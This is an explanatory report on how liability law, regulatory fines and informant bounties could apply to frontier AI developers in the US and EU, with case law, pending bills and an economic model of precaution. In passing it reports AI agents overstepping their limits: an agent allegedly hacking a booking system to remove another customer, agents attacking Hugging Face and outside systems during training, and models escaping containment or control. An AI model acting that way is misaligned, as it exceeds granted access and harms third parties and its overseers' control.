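# Liability, fines and bounties for developers of high-risk AI

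## Three ways to make a developer pay

The law can make a company pay for dangerous conduct in three ways, all of which long predate artificial intelligence. A court can order the company to pay damages, which compensate the people it has harmed. A public authority can impose a regulatory penalty, which is a fine for breaking a safety rule, even if the breach hurt nobody. A statute can also promise a statutory bounty, which is a share of the fine, to a private person whose information or lawsuit exposes the breach.

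Any system of payment is hard to apply to AI developers when the harm will probably never happen but would be enormous if it did. A precaution costs money this year, and the accident it guards against probably wouldn't have happened anyway, so a manager who skips the precaution will usually look right. If the accident does happen, the bill may exceed everything the company owns, and beyond that point a bigger disaster costs the company nothing extra (economists call this the judgment-proof problem). In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he grouped that case with human extinction and the collapse of the courts, and called all of them "practically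 non-compensable".

### Two meanings of "high-risk AI"

The European Union's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI that it calls "high-risk", such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers, marking exams and controlling borders. The software may be simple. A program that ranks CVs can treat thousands of people unfairly, but it will not cause a catastrophe. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that the Act's rules for these systems were still to come.

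In debates about AI safety, "high-risk" usually refers to the power of the system. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The fear is that such a model could contribute to mass casualties or very large losses, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by attacking computer networks. Friedman (2025) includes both accidents and deliberate misuse. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed a statement, quoted by Weil, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the relevant capability already exists. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ketan Ramakrishnan, cites Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

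Frontier models are the main concern here. Wrongful refusals of jobs and loans are numerous and mostly do modest harm, so courts and regulators can learn from repeated cases, which they can't do with catastrophes.

### Damages

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets injured people claim compensation from whoever injured them. The ordinary standard is negligence, under which a person owes damages only if he took less than reasonable care. Weil shows how narrow this inquiry is with the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expects much the same for AI. If a developer ran the standard tests and installed the standard safeguards, but a user got round them and ran a huge scam, the developer would probably owe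 nothing, and no court would examine whether it was reasonable to release so poorly understood a system.

Developers can still be liable for negligence in some cases. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages property on a large scale, and the company may well be liable for its carelessness. Courts also treat breaking a safety statute or falling below industry customs as strong evidence of negligence.

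Strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. It applies to someone whose dynamite blasting hits a neighbour with rubble, and to the owner of a pet tiger that bites someone's hand. US law calls these abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon activities that stay highly risky even when done with care. Weil wants courts to add frontier AI development to the list. Van der Merwe and colleagues find that conceivable but observe that courts rarely extend the list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so for AI if they regard it as socially useful.

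Under product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains that the field mixes tort with contract law. It is only partly strict, although lawyers often describe it that way. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack and bursts in a customer's hand, the maker pays, however good its quality control. But a different test applies when the complaint concerns the design, such as glass that is too thin in every bottle. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, under an influential 1998 restatement of US law, judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is much closer to negligence. Whether an AI model is a "product" remains unsettled in most US states.

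Damages normally cover only the victim's loss. A court can award punitive damages beyond that loss to punish the defendant or deter others. They come up often in the AI debate because Weil would use them to charge a developer for the larger risk it took in a near miss, an incident that did little or moderate harm but could easily have been catastrophic.

Whatever the standard, a victim claiming damages has to show a harm and trace it to the defendant, which can be hard. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Victims do not always have to explain a model's inner workings, though. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that fact alone.

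### Fines

New York City forbids most vehicles to idle for longer than three minutes while parked, and inspectors can issue violations directly, according to the city's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million* (2026). An inspector who finds a delivery truck idling in the fourth minute does not have to show that the exhaust harmed anyone. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be a fine for releasing a model without the safety tests that a statute requires.

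A fine can be imposed before any harm occurs, while the developer is still solvent and the courts still function. This is a large advantage for catastrophic risks, but somebody has to write the right rule beforehand, and the authority has to find out about breaches. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect AI companies to know far more about their systems than regulators do, and a fine that a company does not expect to pay will not change much. The detection probability, which is the chance that a violation is discovered, proved and penalised, therefore matters as much as the size of the fine.

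### Bounties

New York City also pays residents to report idling trucks and buses. A resident films the vehicle and sends the video to the city. If the company is fined, the resident gets 25% of a penalty of between $350 and $2,000, or about $90 to $500 (McGill, 2025, *New York City residents get paid to report polluting commercial vehicles*). Residents who themselves file the case with the city's administrative tribunal get 50%, according to WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts*.

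By its announcement in May 2026, the city had received 62,680 complaints from the public that year. WDEF put one resident's earnings at $895,737 and quoted a council member's complaint that the programme had "become an occupation". The bus industry has challenged the programme in federal court, according to Land Line's *NYC's anti-idling 'bounty hunter' program challenged in federal court* (2026). The city, not the resident, decides guilt, after at least two reviewers, one of them a supervisor, check the submission, according to NYC DEP's *Citizens Air Complaint Program*.

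The 25% route resembles a whistleblower award, in which a person gives a tip to an agency and the agency brings the case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays such awards for tips about financial misconduct. The 50% route is closer to a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of the money recovered. The main American example is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. An agency can ignore a tip, but a qui tam plaintiff can pursue a case even if the agency has little interest in it. However, the plaintiff takes on much of the work and expense of the lawsuit.

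Under a fine-insured bounty system, private hunters would compete to prove violations in court, fines would fund their bounties, and everyone would have to carry insurance that could pay the fines. The economist Robin Hanson described the system in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, but nobody has yet put it into law. The website Extinction Bounties gives the example of a town with litter bounties, where a resident pays $5 a year for a policy that covers 90% of the fine for a first offence.

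Two other schemes have similar names or aims but work differently. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find security flaws in its software, and AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) describes attempts to extend the practice to social harms from algorithms. *AI Safety Bounties*, which grew out of work at the research group Rethink Priorities, uses the term for rewards to people who find problems in powerful models. The company need not have broken any law to pay these bounties, and no authority fines it. Research prizes pay for useful discoveries, such as a better way to make models safe, but do not punish bad conduct.

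A statutory bounty, by contrast, works only if there is already a rule for it to enforce. Hanson would not change who decides which acts are crimes. Extinction Bounties' *Compare and Contrast* similarly suggests using licensing to set the rules and bounties to enforce them. Yet *The Goal*, where the site discusses AI developers, says that the details of what is forbidden should probably stay "a little fuzzy". On its account, today's models appear to be acceptable, but training a more powerful one probably would not be. The fuzziness is a serious weakness, because a bounty hunter cannot easily prove a breach of a fuzzy rule and an insurer will struggle to price the risk of one.

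When there is a clear rule, a bounty can be combined with either fines or liability. Adding a bounty to a fine makes breaches more likely to be detected. A bounty can also help victims who sue for damages, because courts treat the kind of breach an informant exposes as strong evidence of negligence.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers payment | Who detects | Who must prove what | Who pays | Who receives |
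|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Harm | Victim | Victim: harm, cause, lack of reasonable care | Developer or its insurer | Victim |
| Strict liability | Harm | Victim | Victim: harm, cause, an activity under the strict rule | Developer or its insurer | Victim |
| Product liability | Harm from a defect | Victim | Victim: harm, cause, defect | Maker or its insurer | Victim |
| Punitive damages | Harm, plus conduct that deserves punishment | Victim | Victim: a claim for ordinary damages, plus the bad conduct | Developer | Usually the victim |
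| Regulatory penalty | Breach of a rule | Public authority | Authority: the breach | Developer | The state |
| Whistleblower award | Breach of a rule | Informant, often an insider | Agency: the breach | Developer | The state, with a share for the informant |
| Qui tam suit | Breach of a rule that the statute covers | Private plaintiff, often an insider | Plaintiff, or the government if it takes over: the breach | Developer | The state, with a share for the plaintiff |
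| Fine-insured bounty | Breach of a rule | Competing private hunters | Hunter: the breach | Insurer, which charges the developer a premium | Hunter, with any remainder for the state or victims |

The "who pays" column is a simplification. Axios reports that a man in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly got him one by breaking into the booking software and removing another customer. In a more serious case of this kind, the model's maker, the firm that adapted and deployed it, the cloud company that hosted it or the user might have to pay, and courts can divide the bill among them.

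The column on detection leaves out the developer, who is often the first to know of a problem. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of damages can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, since what they find may later help a plaintiff. Whistleblower awards and qui tam suits are meant to address this by paying employees who come forward with evidence.

Far more scholarship exists on liability than on bounties for AI. A forum post applied Hanson's scheme to AI research in 2023, according to Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*. Extinction Bounties has since developed the idea further, but it remains a marginal proposal. The site describes its mechanisms as theoretical and marks several of its pages as under construction. The academic literature on liability for artificial agents goes back at least to a 1996 article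 that Ramakrishnan cites. Most of it favours strict, product or vicarious liability (the kind that makes an employer answer for an employee) over negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some fixes, and points out that it is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

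## What the law provides in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states moving ahead without Congress. An American frontier developer is therefore subject mainly to ordinary state tort law and a few state statutes that carry fines. If it also sells in Europe, it faces stricter product liability and much larger fines. Most other measures are still bills or drafts. Federal bills that Congress has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

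### Negligence and product liability in the United States

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused the plaintiff an injury the law recognises. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on an October discussion in Washington about how these elements apply to AI agents, systems that use a model to act on their own in websites, accounts and other software.

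Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while doing a job for a customer, and the hospital has to cancel operations. The developer may argue that it owed no duty to a hospital it never dealt with. The plaintiff will struggle to define reasonable precautions because, according to Axios, norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. A patient whose health suffers has a recognised injury, but the hospital's claim for lost income is weaker because courts in most states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. The panellists in Keith's report added that liability is harder to establish when a user deliberately directs the agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an open-source model.

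Public authorities also have some existing powers. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the panel that the Commission's ban on unfair or deceptive practices could apply to companies using AI. But the Commission can usually seek fines only from a company that has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. Criminal hacking law generally requires proof of a particular state of mind, which makes prosecution difficult when no person intended the agent to hack anything.

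In a product liability case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A defect can be a fault in manufacture, a fault in design or an inadequate warning. AI complaints will mostly concern design and warnings, because every copy of a model is the same and manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from the rest, are rare.

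The need to show that there is a "product" has been a serious obstacle to product liability claims. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people nearly died after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, so the readers could not sue the publisher under product liability. A developer can make the same argument about a chatbot's text.

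### Is frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity?

Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions. Many American courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, using six factors from section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. A judge weighs the factors together, so a plaintiff need not win on all six. No court has settled how they apply to frontier AI, so the assessments below are arguments the two sides could make.

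| Factor | Training a frontier model | Releasing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Arguable. Most training runs harm nobody, but agents in training have attacked outside systems | Arguable. Release gives many more people the chance to misuse the model, but experts dispute the odds of serious harm |
| Likelihood that any harm will be great | Arguable for the most capable models, though the plaintiff would rely on forecasts | The same |
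| Inability to remove the risk with reasonable care | Weaker for the plaintiff, since better isolation and monitoring could prevent many escapes | Stronger, since users keep finding ways round safeguards |
| Not a matter of common usage | Strong. Only a handful of companies do it | Mixed. Few companies release such models, but a large part of the public uses them |
| Inappropriate to the place | Little help, since moving the data centre would not make a computer network safer | Little help, since the model is available almost everywhere |
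| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed. The benefits come mostly from later use | Weak for most releases, because users value the models |

The third factor is probably the most contested. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. The appeals court refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with careless handling. A developer whose agent escaped through a badly configured network would cite that case. The plaintiff would answer, as Weil does, that nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, so a substantial risk remains even after the developer has taken every reasonable precaution.

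Different factors help a plaintiff depending on whether the claim concerns training or release. Training is easier to call uncommon, while it is easier to argue that release leaves a risk no amount of care will remove. The strongest case may be against a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards. But a judge who sees wide public benefit in open models could still reject that argument.

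Under the shorter test in the newer *Restatement (Third)*, an activity must be outside common usage and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Dropping the separate comparison of danger and social value helps plaintiffs, but the test fits poorly with a cyberattack that causes only financial loss. In the second *Restatement*, the American Law Institute expressly took no position on whether a third party's intentional harm relieves the person carrying on the dangerous activity of liability. That leaves open the case of a terrorist attack planned with a model's help.

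Calo's prediction that courts will refuse to impose strict liability if they think AI is socially useful is therefore plausible, and it rests largely on the sixth factor. He told Axios that negligence liability could still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

### What courts have ruled so far

The most important ruling came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, when a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit over a companion chatbot proceed. Megan Garcia had sued the company, which runs the app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with the app's characters. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions within it. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold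 that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other courts can follow the ruling, but they don't have to.

The distinction between an app and the ideas it expresses matters a good deal for catastrophic harm. If a model writes instructions for making a pathogen, the complaint seems to be about the content of a text, as in the mushroom case. An agent that breaks into a power company's network has done more than express an idea, so the reasoning in *Garcia* fits a claim about the agent more easily, although a plaintiff would still have to prove a defect.

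OpenAI has won one case partly because the plaintiff failed to show negligence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It pointed to the company's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users, and found that Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. Defamation has its own rules, but a plaintiff with a safety claim will also need to show what a reasonable company would have done differently.

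By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance", according to Axios. *Garcia* does not decide these claims. Another pending case, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, concerns sexually explicit images that a chatbot allegedly made from photographs of the plaintiff. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she sued only the chatbot's maker and not the users who typed the prompts. Her complaint claims strict liability for defects in design, manufacture and warnings, as well as negligence and public nuisance. The case should show how far a developer can blame its users.

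### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that supplies a defective component, such as a model inside another firm's product, can be liable alongside that firm. A maker can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it still controls the product through updates.

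The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in three steps:

- A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose what the court ordered. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind typical of such a defect.
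- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption of the defect, the link or both.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A frontier developer would have an interest in using it, since its models sometimes behave in ways it did not expect.

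The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes at all. Only natural persons can claim compensation. If an AI agent shut down a bank, an account holder who lost money would probably have no claim, and neither would the bank. A person injured by a malfunctioning medical system would have a claim. The previous directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items. The new one drops that option, which would matter in a mass-casualty event, though victims could recover only as much as the company was able to pay.

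The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims. A business with purely financial losses would usually have to bring this kind of claim.

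Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fines for most breaches, and national authorities impose them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under Article 101 if they intentionally or negligently break the rules, withhold documents or refuse access for an evaluation. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

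### State statutes and their fines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish reports on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

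The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published plan. That gives the plan some legal force, but it also encourages the developer to promise little. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar to California's law in its approach and revenue threshold. From January 2027, it will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million. Neither state lets victims sue over a breach of these duties, although a breach can still support a negligence claim. Illinois has also legislated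 on frontier models, in SB 315.

| Law or proposal | Status | Conduct | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Law | Using or selling a prohibited kind of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Law | Breaking most other duties | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Law | Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher |
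| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Law | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Law | Breaches by large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | Breaches by large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Federal bill | Disobeying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day |
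| Blackburn's draft | Federal draft | Refusing a mandatory federal evaluation | At least $1 million a day (a minimum) |

For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the 3% ceiling is €600 million. Of the fines already enacted, only the European ones could therefore be more than a small expense for the largest developers. Article 99 sets lower ceilings for smaller companies.

### Federal bills that would create liability

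Several members of Congress want the law to treat AI as a product, as Europe does. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would make AI developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties. It would also make companies that deploy AI liable for misuse that harms others. According to Barnes & Thornburg, individuals, groups of victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue in federal court.

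Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, goes further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would allow claims in negligence, strict liability and warranty for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm. A plaintiff normally has to show that a safer design was available, but the draft would waive this where the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Courts would also refuse to enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the firm wrote, and the firm expected the draft's litigation and compliance burdens to be contentious.

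Disclosures in autumn 2026 moved the debate from chatbots to hacking. In October, after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk reports that the bill would apply federal anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, but failed to install reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop offenders.

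The bill's duty to install reasonable safeguards is closer to negligence than to reckless design, which is how Hawley has described his target. The developer's knowledge would often be easy to prove, since frontier companies test their models' hacking skills and publish the results. A company could not safely skip the tests, because "reason to know" includes what it should have found out. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

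Hawley argued in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that developers would take more care in training if they expected to pay for the results. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, fellow Republicans such as Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the danger of falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation on similar grounds. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised a different problem with the criminal provisions: legislators wrote the intent requirements in hacking law for human offenders. He told the senators that tort law was flexible enough to handle many AI cases, but urged them to adopt strict liability for developers.

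Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties matter because they have no contract with the developer and never agreed to its terms of service. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed the CLAIM Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill among the measures the new Congress might take up.

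Customers are in a weaker position. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract ordinarily cannot take away a stranger's right to sue the provider, but it may prevent the customer from recovering from the provider what it has to pay the stranger. A business customer is also often easier to sue than the company that trained the model.

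### Federal bills built on oversight

Other federal proposals rely on reporting, audits and fines. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They would have to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that hurt nobody, within 72 hours. Larger companies would also need independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, so a company that ignored one for the full period could owe $450 million in fines, even if each day counted as a single violation.

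Anthropic's draft, AEGIS, gives the government a narrower power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and submit to outside evaluators. The Department of Commerce could halt a model only through a federal judge, and would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker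 than the FRONTIER Act.

Both proposals would displace some state law, which has become the main point of dispute. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 among the laws affected. The bill exempts general law, which should leave ordinary tort claims unaffected.

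The industry mostly objects to the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the panel described in Keith's December report that states can test different approaches. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep fraud and children's safety with the states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

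Trahan moved towards the states' side on 19 November, when she released a summary of changes that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the new version by 1 December. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, so Trahan may proceed without him, but Trump could still veto the bill.

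### Proposals to limit liability

Illinois SB 3444 would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or very large property losses, if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Supporters argued that it would focus on serious risks, help avoid a patchwork of state rules, and still let people and businesses use the technology.

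The objection is that a merely careless developer would have paid for a small accident but not for a catastrophe. The judgment-proof problem already weakens damages as a deterrent for the largest harms, and the bill would have removed that deterrent even for catastrophes the company could have paid for. Publishing a safety report is also a much easier condition to meet than operating safely.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let developers have their models certified by private standards bodies approved by the state. Certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury and property damage. That defence would have depended heavily on the certifiers, who would have competed for developers' business. The version later signed may not include these provisions.

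### Protection and payment for informants

Employees who report a danger have some legal protection in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing law. That section forbids retaliation against workers who report a breach of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. But if an employee finds that a model can give effective help with a biological weapon and the company releases it anyway, the section does not protect a report about the release unless it broke a law or regulation.

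SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and reports that the company has broken SB 53. It mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger could be left unprotected. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

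The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give wider protection across the country. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, double back pay and damages. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the bill the strongest proposal to date because it covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety even where no law forbids the conduct. They want Congress to add a ban on imposing silencing agreements, protection for unpaid outside testers, and an express rule against taking back an employee's shares. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

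The bill would not pay awards to informants. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Congress typically creates awards when it sets overarching standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces U.S. export controls, can already impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. A bill before Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties for breaking export rules, including those on advanced AI chips. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025. In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) calculates that an insider could have earned more than $150 million by reporting the chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC allegedly made for Huawei.

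Penalties would also fund the programme's staff, which matters because a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia when Grunewald wrote. He acknowledges that large awards could tempt employees to exaggerate or to bypass their employer's internal channels. His main worry is that many smugglers are small foreign resellers, which the United States may be unable to fine and which may be unable to pay. The bill is not among the four chip measures that Lau and colleagues name as sources for language in the year-end defence bill. Even if it passed, it would reward tips about where chips go, not about how a developer trains or tests its models.

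No jurisdiction in the United States or the European Union appears to pay specifically for tips about breaches of AI safety rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no bounty. The EU's whistleblower rules, which now cover breaches of the AI Act, protect informants from retaliation but do not provide for paying them. A new US Justice Department programme pays $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges, but only for certain health-care and benefits fraud, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026).

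An employee of an AI company can therefore receive an award only if the same conduct also broke another law. If the company misled investors about its safety testing, the Securities and Exchange Commission might pay for the tip. If it lied about safety to win a government contract, the employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act. An employee who proved only that the company had ignored its published safety plan would receive no award, although California could collect up to $1 million per violation.

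## Economic models of liability

Economists usually judge a liability rule by whether it leads people to take the precautions that are worth their cost. Their standard model has one injurer, such as a firm, and victims who cannot protect themselves. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets it out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005).

### How much care a firm takes

The firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as the firm spends more, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident causes harm H. The expected cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

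x + p(x)H

The efficient level of care, x*, minimizes the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm. Some risk usually remains, because removing it would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its care and also pays H whenever it causes an accident. Its expected cost is then x + p(x)H, the same as society's, so it chooses x*.

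Suppose courts apply a negligence rule and set the required level of care at x*. A firm that spends x* owes nothing if an accident happens, so spending more would be a waste. A firm that spends less is liable, and its expected cost is x + p(x)H. That sum is at least x* + p(x*)H, which is more than x*. So the firm again chooses x*. Shavell credits a 1973 paper by John Brown with the proof that both rules lead to efficient care.

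A hypothetical frontier developer has a model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, so society would gain $3 billion a year after paying for the precaution. If the developer could pay any judgment in full, strict liability would cost it an average of $10 billion a year without the precaution and $7 billion with it. Negligence would cost it $10 billion without the precaution and $2 billion with it. The developer would therefore take the precaution under either rule.

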